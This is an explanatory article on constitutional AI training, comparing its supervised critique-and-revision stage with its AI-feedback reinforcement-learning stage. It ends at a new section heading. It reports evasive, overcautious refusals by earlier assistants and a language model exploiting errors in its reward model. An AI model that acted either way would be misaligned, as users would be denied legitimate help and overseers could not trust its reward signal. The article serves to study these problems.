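# The supervised and reinforcement-learning stages of constitutional AI training compared

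## The problem constitutional training set out to solve

Constitutional AI is a method for training a language model to be harmless. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Constitutional AI* (December 2022). Earlier methods relied on tens of thousands of human judgments about which answers are harmful. Constitutional AI replaces those judgments with a short written list of principles, called the constitution, and a model that applies them.

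The training has two stages. In the supervised stage, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, and the developers train a model to reproduce the rewritten versions. In the reinforcement-learning stage, a model judges which of two answers better fits the principles, and these judgements supply a reward for further training. A developer can stop after the supervised stage, which is much simpler to run, so it matters how much the reinforcement learning adds.

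### From pretraining to human feedback

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue text fluently but is not yet an assistant. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Starting from the pretrained model GPT-3, their team at OpenAI used three steps to train it to follow instructions.

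The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model further to reproduce target answers. A team of 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the developers trained the model on them, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The developers used these rankings to train a preference model (OpenAI's term is reward model), which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. In the last step, the language model wrote new answers, the preference model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

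Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model against a reward learned from human comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control. RLHF worked well enough to change how companies build assistants. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

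The scores of a preference model have a definite meaning. If answer A scores r(A) and answer B scores r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

When two responses have equal scores, the preference model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

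Supervisors therefore have to write good answers for SFT, but for reinforcement learning they only have to recognise the better of two answers. With reinforcement learning, the model can in principle learn to give answers that nobody demonstrated, but it can also learn to satisfy the preference model in ways that people would not endorse.

Bai, Jones and colleagues measured the risk of a language model exploiting errors in its reward model in Anthropic's earlier RLHF paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (April 2022). They split their comparisons in half, trained a separate preference model on each half, and used only one as the reward. The two preference models agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used as the reward gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the language model had begun to exploit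 errors particular to that preference model.

One common safeguard is the KL penalty, which is subtracted from the reward and grows as the model moves further from its starting version. Anthropic set this penalty so low in the April project that the researchers thought it might be unnecessary.

A later technique, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on fixed pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate preference model or fresh sampling. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) reported that DPO, with almost no tuning, performed similarly to or better than existing RLHF algorithms. This makes DPO attractive to teams that cannot run full reinforcement learning.

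### Compliance on one side, evasion on the other

The April 2022 project also ran into the problem that constitutional AI later addressed. Anthropic wanted an assistant that was both helpful and harmless, and collected separate human comparisons for each quality. Crowdworkers chatted with models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and chose between two answers at every turn. In the helpfulness task, they asked for ordinary assistance and picked the more helpful and honest answer. In the harmlessness task, they wrote red-team prompts, which try to draw out harmful answers such as help with planning a bank robbery, and picked the *more harmful* answer. The first round produced 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

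The helpfulness and harmlessness datasets conflicted. When Bai and colleagues trained a preference model on helpfulness alone, it did much worse than chance at identifying the less harmful answer, which means it had learned something close to the opposite ranking. A model trained on harmlessness alone did equally badly on helpfulness. Training on a mixture of the two worked better with larger preference models. When the researchers raised the weight on harmlessness tenfold, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in their smallest model and by 1.5% in their largest.

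The assistants trained on these scores showed the same conflict. A helpful-only model, trained by RLHF on helpfulness comparisons alone, tends to comply with users' requests, even harmful ones, and red-teamers found such models far easier to exploit. An HH RLHF model, trained on human comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness, was much less harmful. But many early versions gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. When asked who the most beautiful person is, even a later version replied that it had no criteria for deciding and no opinions on beauty.

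Evasive refusals shut a topic down without engaging with it or explaining why. In December 2022, Bai and colleagues wrote that the earlier assistant could get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable question.

The researchers thought crowdworkers had rewarded evasion. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, an April 2023 policy memo that shares its title with the research paper, also states that crowdworkers often reward evasive responses to unethical requests. A reply such as "I can't answer that" is about as harmless as a reply can be, so it scores very well on red-team prompts. It is also easy to learn, since the model only has to recognise that a request is harmful, whereas being helpful takes a different kind of competence for every request. The researchers concluded that training had pushed harmlessness too far while helpfulness still had room to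 improve.

The design of the data made matters worse because workers on the harmlessness task chose the more harmful answer at each turn, which moved their conversations steadily towards bad behaviour. After the first turn, the data contained almost no examples of a sophisticated reply to a harmful request, one that explains the objection and perhaps tries to talk the user out of the plan. A model therefore could not learn from this data to be what the researchers called a "hostage negotiator".

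The evasiveness may have come from the workers' taste or from the instructions they received, and Bai and colleagues acknowledged the second possibility in a footnote to the December paper. If the instructions were the main cause, Anthropic could have reduced evasion with human feedback alone, by asking workers to choose the best available answer. The April paper described a partial fix, training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and proposed the change in instructions for future work. An improvement in constitutional AI over the old HH RLHF model is therefore weaker evidence for preferring AI judges to human judges than it may first appear.

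The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness persists beyond this dataset. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared preference models trained for helpfulness, for harmlessness and for both, and found that optimising for both still creates tension within the model. The two goals do not always conflict, however, as the models trained for harmlessness did better on adversarial tests of helpfulness, where some answers look useful but are misleading or imprecise. The same models showed a form of the earlier evasion problem, doing poorly on tasks where a proper answer is preferable to a refusal.

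### What the 2022 paper aimed for

Bai and colleagues gave four reasons for developing constitutional AI. The broadest was to scale supervision by using AI to help people oversee AI with less but better human input. Models already matched or exceeded human performance on some tasks, and the researchers expected this to become more common, so methods that depend on people checking everything would eventually be inadequate. They said the approach would work only if the supervising model kept up with the capabilities of the model it supervised and stayed aligned with its developers' intentions. They also acknowledged that automating more of the supervision could obscure how decisions are made.

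Another aim was to train an assistant that wasn't evasive. It would still decline unethical requests, but it would always engage with the user and explain why it declined. The researchers had safety reasons for this as well as practical ones. They hoped to scale up automated red-teaming, but intensive harmlessness training with the earlier method would have produced a model that simply refused to help.

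The researchers also wanted to make the governing principles visible. Companies often keep their preference labels private, and publishing them would not help much, because nobody can read tens of thousands of comparisons and summarise what they jointly teach. A list of principles is short enough to read. The researchers wanted models to write out their reasoning during training for the same purpose. The list shows what the developers asked for, but testing is still needed to find out whether the trained model follows it.

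Finally, the researchers wanted to avoid collecting new harm labels every time the objective changed. A developer who revises the definition of a harmful answer needs fresh human comparisons under RLHF, but under constitutional AI can edit the constitution and run the process again. Another benefit, according to the Anthropic memo, is that fewer crowdworkers have to read offensive material.

This saving applies only to harm. Human comparisons still supplied the training signal for helpfulness, and people had written many of the red-team prompts.

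None of the four aims requires reinforcement learning. A model that revises its answers under written principles already needs no human harm labels, and it can already learn to explain its refusals. The reason to add the second stage is performance. According to the paper, the supervised stage gets the model "on-distribution", and the reinforcement-learning stage refines and significantly improves the result.

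A model is "on-distribution" for reinforcement learning when it already tends to give the kind of answers that training should reward. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model produces. If a model almost never explains an objection politely, training may take a long time to find such answers, or may converge on something easier, such as a flat refusal. The supervised stage makes good answers common from the start. Bai and colleagues expected this to reduce the need for exploration and shorten the reinforcement learning that follows. They noted that the supervised methods may be especially accessible, because they need no efficient reinforcement-learning implementation. They raised this as a risk, since it makes harmful systems easier to train too, but it also gives small developers a reason to ask whether the first stage is enough.

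### The four models and how to read their ratings

The 2022 experiments compare four kinds of model, including SL-CAI, which has completed only the supervised stage, and RL-CAI, which has completed both stages.

| Model | Starts from | Further training | Source of harm comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | Pretrained model | RLHF on helpfulness | None |
| HH RLHF | Pretrained model | RLHF on helpfulness and harmlessness | Crowdworkers |
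| SL-CAI | Pretrained model | SFT on revised answers to red-team prompts and on ordinary helpful answers | None |
| RL-CAI | SL-CAI | Reinforcement learning on helpfulness and harmlessness | A model applying the constitution |

The helpful-only model serves as a baseline and also writes the target answers for the supervised stage. SL-CAI therefore learns from a model already trained with RLHF, so "supervised only" describes the last step of SL-CAI's training better than its full history.

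Comparing SL-CAI with RL-CAI best shows the value of the second stage, because RL-CAI is SL-CAI with reinforcement learning added. The test is imperfect because the second stage also introduces human helpfulness comparisons, which had influenced SL-CAI only indirectly through its teacher's answers, so a gain in helpfulness need not come from the constitution. Differences between RL-CAI and HH RLHF are harder to interpret because the two models have different starting points and different sources of harm judgments.

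Anthropic reported the ratings as Elo scores, a system best known from chess. Crowdworkers talked to two models at once and chose the better answer at each turn, and the researchers fitted a score to each model from the resulting win rates. If one model leads another by D points, its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of comparisons, because 10^(−100/400) is about 0.56 and 1/1.56 is about 0.64. A 200-point lead corresponds to about 76%, and equal scores to 50%.

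Only differences between Elo scores are meaningful, because the researchers can set any model's score to zero. In one plot, they chose SL-CAI. A negative score therefore means only that a model loses to the reference model more often than it wins, not that it is harmful or useless. Helpfulness and harmlessness have separate scales, and a lead in harmlessness reflects the instructions crowdworkers received about which answers to prefer, including how to treat evasive ones.

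## The supervised stage: critique, revision and fine-tuning

At the start of the supervised stage, the helpful-only model is instructed to critique and rewrite its own responses. This step relies on the model's ability to follow instructions and involves no training.

### How a model critiques and revises its answer

The developers first give the helpful-only model a red-team prompt and sample an answer, which is usually harmful. In an example from Bai and colleagues (December 2022), a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an invented app.

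Next, the developers add a pre-written request for a critique to the end of the conversation. In one version, the model has to identify ways in which its last answer is "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal". In the wifi case, the model replied that hacking into someone else's network invades their privacy and may be illegal. The developers then add another pre-written request, this time for a rewrite without the harmful content. The model's new answer advised against the hack and warned of legal trouble. The developers keep only the original prompt and the rewritten answer.

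The prompt and revised response have the same format as the original exchange, so the model can critique and revise the response again. Bai and colleagues ran four rounds for every prompt.

In this stage, a principle is a pair of requests, one for the critique and one for the revision. The researchers wrote 16 pairs and drew one at random in each round. Many are general requests to remove harm, worded slightly differently. Others concern something specific, such as gender bias or content unsuitable for young children, and one is about bringing the answer closer to what a sensitive friend or therapist might say.

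The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, so the researchers placed five worked examples before the requests. In two of them, the original answer is already good, the critique contains no objection and the revision repeats the answer word for word. These two are useful because the procedure asks for a critique of every answer, and a model could easily invent a fault in an answer that has none.

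### Four revisions of an answer about theft

The longest example in the paper shows both the procedure's strength and this weakness. A user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the 52-billion-parameter helpful-only model answers with practical tips.

In its first critique, the model wrote that it had given advice on committing a crime and, less convincingly, that the thefts it had suggested could hurt lower-income communities. In the first revision, it removed all of the advice, called stealing unethical and illegal, and suggested assistance programmes or food banks in case the user was having trouble affording groceries.

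The model called this new answer "perfect" in its second critique, and the second revision changed only a few words. In the third critique, the model wrote that the answer should mention that theft is illegal, although it already did. The third revision made the same point more forcefully and added a plea not to commit a crime.

In the fourth round, the model wrote that frank talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, though nothing in the conversation suggested that a child was asking. The objection closely matches the principle about content for children, which had presumably been randomly selected for that round. The fourth revision removed the reference to the law and ended with a line about treating others ethically and respectfully.

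All four revisions are harmless, but the last is arguably the worst for an adult reader because it leaves out a relevant fact. In their other samples, Bai and colleagues similarly found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm and later ones made minor changes. Because the principles are drawn at random, they will often be a poor fit for the conversation. If all 16 are equally likely in every round, the children's principle will be applied at least once in four rounds to about 23% of prompts, regardless of who is asking.

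### The training data

Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of the red-team prompts in earlier projects. A pretrained model generated another 140,335 after seeing a few examples. The researchers added ordinary requests for help, all written by crowdworkers, and sampled two answers to each request from the helpful-only model without critique or revision.

| Prompts | Number | Answers per prompt | Total answers |
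|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team, human-written | 42,496 | 4 revisions | 169,984 |
| Red-team, model-generated | 140,335 | 4 revisions | 561,340 |
| Helpfulness, human-written | 135,296 | 2 unrevised answers | 270,592 |

The paper's introduction describes training only on the final revisions, but its fuller account of the method includes the revisions from every step. On that account, the data contain about 2.7 revised answers for every ordinary helpful one. The researchers then produced SL-CAI by fine-tuning a pretrained model on the mixture for one epoch (a single pass through the data) at half the pretraining learning rate.

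The ordinary answers are there to preserve helpfulness. A pretrained model learns how to behave as an assistant from the examples it gets, and almost every red-team prompt calls for some kind of objection. A model trained on the revisions alone would see hardly any cases where it should simply help, and might well start objecting to everything. Training on both kinds of example lets it learn to tell the two situations apart.

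### What the internal tests measured

Bai's team checked the revisions with preference models, which is much cheaper than asking crowdworkers. They used models trained on human comparisons for harmlessness, for helpfulness and for both together to score the original answers and all four revisions on a set of red-team prompts. The harmlessness and combined scores rose with every revision, but the pure helpfulness scores fell.

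The fall in helpfulness is less worrying than it sounds, because a preference model trained only on helpfulness favours compliance. When the request is for help with theft, a good revision should score badly. The result is weak evidence of how the trained model will handle ordinary requests.

One caveat to the rise in harmlessness is that preference-model scores become less calibrated at high values, so a higher score no longer reliably means an answer that people would prefer. In their April paper, Bai and colleagues looked at pairs of answers that both scored above a threshold, and found that as the threshold rose, the preference model became worse at predicting which one people would choose. They thought that good answers might be harder to tell apart, and pointed out that the training data contained few very good ones. Two high-scoring answers also tend to have similar scores, which makes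 the choice harder to predict. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reported a comparable limit in newer models, where scores initially tracked win rates judged by another language model, DeepSeek-V3, but the relationship weakened above a score of about 0.8.

The improvement from the original answer to the first revision is the most believable part of the result. The later gains fall in the range where the scores are least reliable, and the researchers found them hard to see when they read the revisions. The harmlessness comparisons also came from the period when crowdworkers probably rewarded evasion, so it may be impossible to tell a thoughtful objection from a flat refusal by a high score alone. However, few of the revisions looked evasive to the researchers.

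Training separate models on different numbers of revisions would be a more direct test. Bai and colleagues trained such a series, from a model that learned only from first revisions to one that learned from all four. They published no scores for the series, only for SL-CAI itself, which crowdworkers rated between the helpful-only and HH RLHF models on harmlessness.

The number of principles did not significantly affect the harmlessness scores. The researchers still valued a larger set because they believed it made the revised answers more diverse, which would give the later reinforcement learning more to explore. They did not measure this diversity. A later Anthropic paper, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", and found that the largest dialogue models could generalise from it. That experiment used the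 principle to produce AI feedback rather than revisions, so it supports the 2022 finding only by analogy.

### Whether the critique is necessary

The researchers also tried asking for revisions without a critique first. For small models, revisions that followed a critique scored higher on harmlessness. For large models, the two methods scored about the same, with critiques slightly ahead. The researchers found some of the 52-billion-parameter model's critiques reasonable, but many were inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers.

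One likely explanation is that the revision request already specifies the harms to remove, so a capable model can act on it without first explaining where the harm lies. A capable model may also be good at ignoring bad advice. In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) assigned writing, critiquing and revising to models of different sizes, on tasks such as meeting planning and logic puzzles. They read 50 cases in which a very small reviser, with 0.6 billion parameters, had made a much larger model's answer worse. In nine cases the critique was misleading and the small reviser followed it, whereas a reviser with 32 billion parameters ignored the bad suggestions. In the other 41 the critique was not misleading, but the small reviser damaged correct parts of the answer.

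Critiques helped more in the same experiments than in the 2022 paper. With the large reviser, adding critiques from even the 0.6-billion-parameter model improved results by 4.6 to 9.7 percentage points over direct revision on four of the five tasks. The size of the critic mattered little. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), which tested self-correction in mathematics, reports results closer to those of the 2022 paper. A critique step helped in most settings, most clearly for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy on one standard problem set rose from 55.6% to 58.0%.

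An OpenAI paper from June 2022, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues), was less favourable to critiques. It compared revision with critiques and direct revision on summaries. Critiques appeared to beat direct revision only when the researchers generated several and kept the one that a model rated most helpful. Small models gained little or nothing from either method.

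Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this disagreement. An error in a meeting schedule is hard to spot, so a critique that locates it gives the reviser new information. With a red-team prompt, the problem is usually obvious from the request, so a critique adds less.

Bai and colleagues kept the critiques in their main experiments because they thought critiques might make the model's reasoning more transparent and help it find subtler harms. But they also observed that the model often wrote an inaccurate critique followed by a good revision. This weakens the transparency argument, because such a critique is not a reliable account of why the answer changed. The argument about subtle harms is more plausible, but these tests did not isolate subtle cases.

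### What imitation can and cannot teach

Fine-tuning uses the same objective as pretraining, predicting the next token, and applies it to the selected answers. For a prompt x and a target answer with tokens y₁ to yₙ, training reduces

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)],

where p is the probability that the model gives to each target token after seeing everything before it. The loss shrinks as the model becomes more likely to write exactly the target answer.

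The prompt in this formula includes neither a principle nor a critique, so SL-CAI learns to produce on its first attempt the kind of answer that the helpful-only model reached only after a draft, a critique and a rewrite. It can learn a style of response this way, such as declining politely and pointing to a legitimate alternative.

However, the objective weights every revision equally. All four answers about grocery theft are targets, so a model that fitted the data perfectly would produce each about a quarter of the time, including the one adapted for children. The model therefore learns to write a typical revision, even when the data contains a better one.

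Supervised fine-tuning also never trains the model directly against worse answers. Every chain of revisions starts with a harmful answer, but the loss does not include it. Raising the probability of a target token does lower the probability of the alternatives at that point, since the probabilities must add up to one. But this pressure is indirect, and the training may also make unwanted answers that resemble the target more likely.

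Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a model of 350 million parameters on only the preferred answers from Anthropic's published human comparisons, and tracked the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answers. Both probabilities rose, and the rejected answer sometimes ended up more likely than the preferred one. Training on good answers alone therefore does not guarantee that a model moves away from bad ones. The effect could be weaker in constitutional AI, where a harmful answer and its revision may differ more than two ordinary samples do, and larger models may behave differently.

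*NFT* (2025) describes a supervised fine-tuning method for mathematics in which a model also learns from its own incorrect answers. The method improved substantially on the supervised baselines and performed comparably to leading reinforcement-learning algorithms. Some of the advantage that people attribute to reinforcement learning may therefore come from negative examples. Mathematical answers are much easier to mark right or wrong than answers about harm, so the result may not fully carry over to harmlessness training.

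The quality of the revisions also limits what SL-CAI can learn. If the revisions share a fault, the model is trained to reproduce it. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) attributed a small Llama model's collapse to revisions too poor for effective fine-tuning. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that removing a constitution-guided rewrite undid most of the gain from one supervised dataset. A developer can use a stronger model to write the revisions, but SL-CAI still has no training signal for improving on them.

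A learned judge can provide such a signal. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) asked why reinforcement learning with a reward model often beats training directly on the same data, even though the reward model can't add information to that data. They found most support for an explanation that applies when judging an answer is easier than writing one. In such tasks, a fairly simple judge is easy to learn, and reinforcement learning can limit its search to ways of answering that satisfy the judge.

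The supervised stage already uses a model's judgement through the critiques, but it may leave some of it unused. Saunders and colleagues found signs that models can detect more flaws in answers than they describe, and saw no evidence that this gap was closing in larger models. Asking a model which of two answers is better, without requiring it to explain what is wrong with either, could therefore use knowledge that its written critiques leave out.

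## The reinforcement-learning stage: AI comparisons, a preference model and policy training

In the second stage, a model compares answers instead of rewriting them. SL-CAI, the model from the supervised stage, writes two answers to a red-team prompt, and a separate feedback model picks the less harmful one. Bai and colleagues train a preference model on many such choices and use its scores as the reward for training SL-CAI further. They took this pipeline from their earlier RLHF work and changed only the source of the harm comparisons, while crowdworkers still supplied all the helpfulness comparisons.

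### How the feedback model compares two answers

The feedback model is usually a pretrained language model with no assistant training, so the researchers write each comparison as a text for it to continue. The text gives the conversation so far, a principle for choosing between answers, the two answers marked (A) and (B), and finally the words "The answer is:". The probabilities the model then assigns to (A) and (B) measure its preference between the answers. The researchers also place several solved examples in the same format before the comparison.

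In this stage, each principle is a single instruction for choosing between answers, rather than a pair of requests as in the supervised stage. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 and drew one at random for each comparison. One instruction is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say", and another is to choose the one that sounds more like Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi. Three include warnings against answers that sound preachy, accusatory or condescending. The researchers tried such wording to discourage overreaction, and thought it improved the models' behaviour.

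Three of the principles also mention helpfulness, and several don't mention harm and call only for something like the friendlier or more thoughtful answer. The paper describes the resulting data as harmlessness comparisons, but they also reward tact and warmth.

Drawing principles at random does less harm here than in the supervised stage, where SL-CAI learned to imitate answers such as the reply about theft adapted for children. One of the new principles also asks for the more "family-friendly" answer, but each time it is drawn, it affects only one pair's label. The preference model is trained on all the labels, so its scores should reflect something like an average over the 16 principles. Bai and colleagues found, based on qualitative observation, that using many principles made the preference model notably more robust than using one for every label.

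In the multiple-choice format, the order of the answers can influence the choice. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, had Google's PaLM 2 models choose between two summaries, then swapped the summaries and asked again. The largest model chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, and the smallest in 56%. Lee and colleagues corrected for this by averaging the results from both orders. The 2022 paper describes no such correction in its labelling procedure. If the order of the answers was random, position bias would have made the labels noisier without favouring any particular kind of answer.

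### From probabilities to soft labels

The feedback model's preference becomes a number between 0 and 1, called a soft label. If a and b are the log-probabilities of (A) and (B), the label is

q = e^a / (e^a + e^b).

Suppose the feedback model gives answers A and B log-probabilities of −0.9 and −1.6. These correspond to probabilities of about 0.41 and 0.20, with the remainder on other continuations. Dividing 0.41 by the sum of the two gives a label of about 0.67, a modest preference for answer A.

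The preference model gives the two answers scores r(A) and r(B), which imply a probability p that A is better, through the same formula as in RLHF. Training then reduces

loss = −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)].

This loss is lowest when p equals q, which happens when

r(A) − r(B) = log(q / (1 − q)).

For a label of 0.67, the ideal score gap is about 0.7. This is also the difference between the two log-probabilities, −0.9 and −1.6, because normalising them does not change their difference. The preference model will not match every ideal gap exactly, since it has to fit hundreds of thousands of comparisons with one set of parameters.

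A hard label would record only that the feedback model preferred A, and set q to 1. The loss would then keep falling however large the gap became. Human comparisons are usually hard labels too, but people disagree. If 67 of 100 workers prefer the first kind of answer to the second, the loss over all their labels is also lowest at a gap of about 0.7. A feedback model that always reports its preferred answer would choose the first kind all 100 times, and the data would not show its uncertainty.

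Bai and colleagues found that soft labels gave much better results than hard ones when the feedback model answered directly. They suspected this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning choices given a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. The labels of their 52-billion-parameter feedback model were reasonably well calibrated on a set of test questions.

Later work on AI judges also supports keeping the probabilities. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared taking a model's most likely verdict with averaging all the possible verdicts, weighted by their probabilities. Averaging was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. They measured the accuracy of the judgements but did not train assistants on them.

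### Reasoning first, and the 40–60% clamp

The researchers also tested a variant in which the feedback model reasons in writing before it chooses, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. They used the helpful-only model for this because it typically writes better reasoning than a pretrained one. They rephrased the comparison as a conversation and started the model's reply with "Let's think step-by-step".

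People wrote several examples to show the model how to compare two answers. In one, a user asks about the weakest points in the human anatomy. Both answers list places such as the eyes, throat and groin, but one also describes how to injure them. According to the example's reasoning, the other answer is better because it gives the facts without unnecessary detail about attacking someone.

Written reasoning makes a judgement easier to inspect, but it makes the soft label a poor measure of uncertainty. The reasoning usually ends by stating which option is better, so the probability of the answer that follows is near 0 or 1. This happens even when the decision was close and a second attempt at the reasoning might have reached the opposite conclusion.

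Bai and colleagues dealt with this by clamping the probabilities, raising any below 40% to 40% and lowering any above 60% to 60%. The loss formula shows how much this changes what the preference model has to learn.

| Label for the preferred answer | Ideal score gap |
|---|---|
| 0.60 (upper limit of the 40–60% clamp) | 0.41 |
| 0.67 (the soft label worked out above) | 0.7 |
| 0.80 (upper limit of a 20–80% clamp) | 1.39 |
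| 0.98 (a typical overconfident label) | 3.9 |
| 1.00 (a hard label) | No finite gap is enough |

Almost all the labels were extreme before clamping, so most must have ended up at exactly 0.40 or 0.60. Clamping therefore preserved the feedback model's choice of answer but very little information about how close that choice was.

A 20–80% clamp improved the results slightly, and a 40–60% clamp improved them further, so the researchers used 40–60% for their main results. Without clamping, the trained models learned to give more extreme responses. These comparisons, like the one between soft and hard labels, were qualitative, and the paper gives no separate ratings for models trained with each kind of label.

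A more principled solution would be to sample several chains of reasoning for each pair and average the resulting probabilities. Close decisions would then produce labels near 0.5, though the model would have to generate several times as much text. The researchers recognised that soft labels would require multiple samples, but chose to clamp the probabilities for training.

Wang and colleagues found the same overconfidence in newer models. When GPT-4o chose between two answers on one benchmark, reasoning first reduced the standard deviation of its judgements from 0.065 to 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its accuracy fell from 90.5% to 88.6%. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, improved from 68.6% to 74.2% on the same task, so reasoning can help a weak judge more than the lost information hurts it.

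For harmlessness, Lee and colleagues found that reasoning helped only slightly. With brief instructions, it raised a PaLM 2 model's agreement with human labels from 69.4% to 70.6%. With detailed instructions, agreement was 70.1% with or without reasoning. Giving the model two solved examples with no reasoning worked better than any of these, at 72.1%.

### Testing the feedback model on 438 questions

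This stage depends on whether a language model can recognise the better of two answers. Bai and colleagues tested this on 438 questions, each a conversation with two possible final answers. Of these, 221 came from an earlier Anthropic project and covered helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Models could already answer well over 90% of them correctly, so the researchers wrote 217 harder ones. Most of the new questions were about subtle kinds of harm, and in some the correct choice was a harmless and helpful answer over an evasive one.

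The researchers compared language models answering multiple-choice questions with preference models trained on several hundred thousand human comparisons. Chain-of-thought reasoning significantly improved the larger language models' accuracy, and averaging over five reasoning samples improved it slightly more. At 52 billion parameters, the language models were approaching the accuracy of the human-trained preference models, and the trend suggested that larger ones would be competitive.

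In two smaller tests, models judged whether an assistant had behaved harmfully in each of 254 conversations, and sorted 287 harmful conversations into nine categories. Solved examples and reasoning significantly improved results on the first task. Lee and colleagues later found a similar benefit from size when models compared summaries. The smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with human choices 62.7% of the time, and the largest 78.0%.

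The 438-question test is encouraging but limited evidence for the training method. Anthropic researchers decided which answers were correct, so a high score shows agreement with them and not necessarily with users. That may be an appropriate standard for a method in which the developers write the principles, but it differs from matching ordinary human judgement. In their April paper, Bai and colleagues cited an average human score of 75% on the older questions, compared with 86% for their preference model.

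The training comparisons may also have been harder than the test. Researchers wrote the test questions to have a better and a worse answer, but two SL-CAI answers to the same prompt may be almost equally good. The feedback model in the basic version of RL-CAI answered without reasoning, which was less accurate for large models. A preference model can tolerate many wrong labels if the mistakes are random, because they partly cancel out across similar pairs, but it cannot correct a consistent bias in the feedback model.

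### Human labels for helpfulness, AI labels for harmlessness

The preference model was trained on both kinds of comparison at once. Reinforcement learning then used the prompts from the supervised stage and many new ones generated by a model.

| Data | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for the preference model | 182,831, made by the feedback model | 135,296, made by crowdworkers |
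| Prompts reused from the supervised stage | 182,831 | 135,296 |
| Additional prompts for reinforcement learning | 491,142 | 474,300 |
| Total prompts for reinforcement learning | 673,973 | 609,596 |

Bai and colleagues created one AI comparison for each red-team prompt from the supervised stage, and these comparisons made up about 57% of the preference data. The additional prompts, almost a million in total, needed no labels because a trained preference model can score an answer to any prompt. To compare the methods fairly, they used the same training prompts for every reinforcement-learning run in the paper, including the runs based on human feedback.

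Because helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, a reward based only on the AI comparisons might have taught the RL-CAI model to treat ordinary users like red-teamers. The human comparisons counteract this, since raters would prefer a useful answer to a cooking question over a needless objection.

The researchers expected that a pretrained model with extensive prompting could learn helpfulness without human feedback, but they left this for future work. The 2022 results therefore show that AI feedback can replace human judgements of harm when plenty of human judgements of helpfulness are available, but not that a model can be trained on AI feedback alone.

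### Training against the preference model

As in RLHF, the model writes answers and the preference model scores them. The algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), compares each score with a predicted score. It makes answers that score above the prediction more likely and those that score below it less likely, while limiting how much the model changes in each update. The updated model then answers more prompts.

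Reinforcement learning penalizes bad answers directly. The model also learns from its own current answers, which can become better than any in the fine-tuning data.

SL-CAI generated the answers for the AI comparisons and was also the starting point for reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues suspected that using the same model for both would work better, because the preference model would begin by scoring answers similar to those it had learned from. This advantage fades as reinforcement learning changes SL-CAI, which eventually generates answers unlike any in the comparison data, and the preference model scores those less reliably. With too much training, the answers can become harsh or formulaic.

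One remedy is to collect new comparisons from the updated model and train the preference model again. Anthropic had done this with human feedback, updating its models about once a week, and Bai and colleagues suggested that AI feedback could automate the whole process. Lee and colleagues tried removing the preference model. During reinforcement learning, their feedback model rated each new answer from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average rating, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each score. In a summarisation task, human judges preferred the resulting model to one trained through a preference model 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length. The disadvantage is that the feedback model has to run on every answer during training.

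If π₀ is the starting model, π the model in training and r the reward, the objective with a KL penalty is to maximise

average r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here x is a prompt and y an answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* gives the known solution to this problem, from which DPO is derived:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Under this objective, the best model's probability for each answer is therefore the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1. Answers with high rewards gain probability at the expense of others, but the starting model still influences the result.

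The formula also helps explain why overconfident labels produced extreme models. With β = 0.5, for example, if the preference model learns a gap of 3.9 between two answers, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the better one by about 2,400. With the clamped gap of 0.41, it multiplies them by only 2.25. Many answers that are just slightly better on some principle would therefore dominate under the first reward but become only somewhat more common under the second.

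### Why the supervised stage comes first

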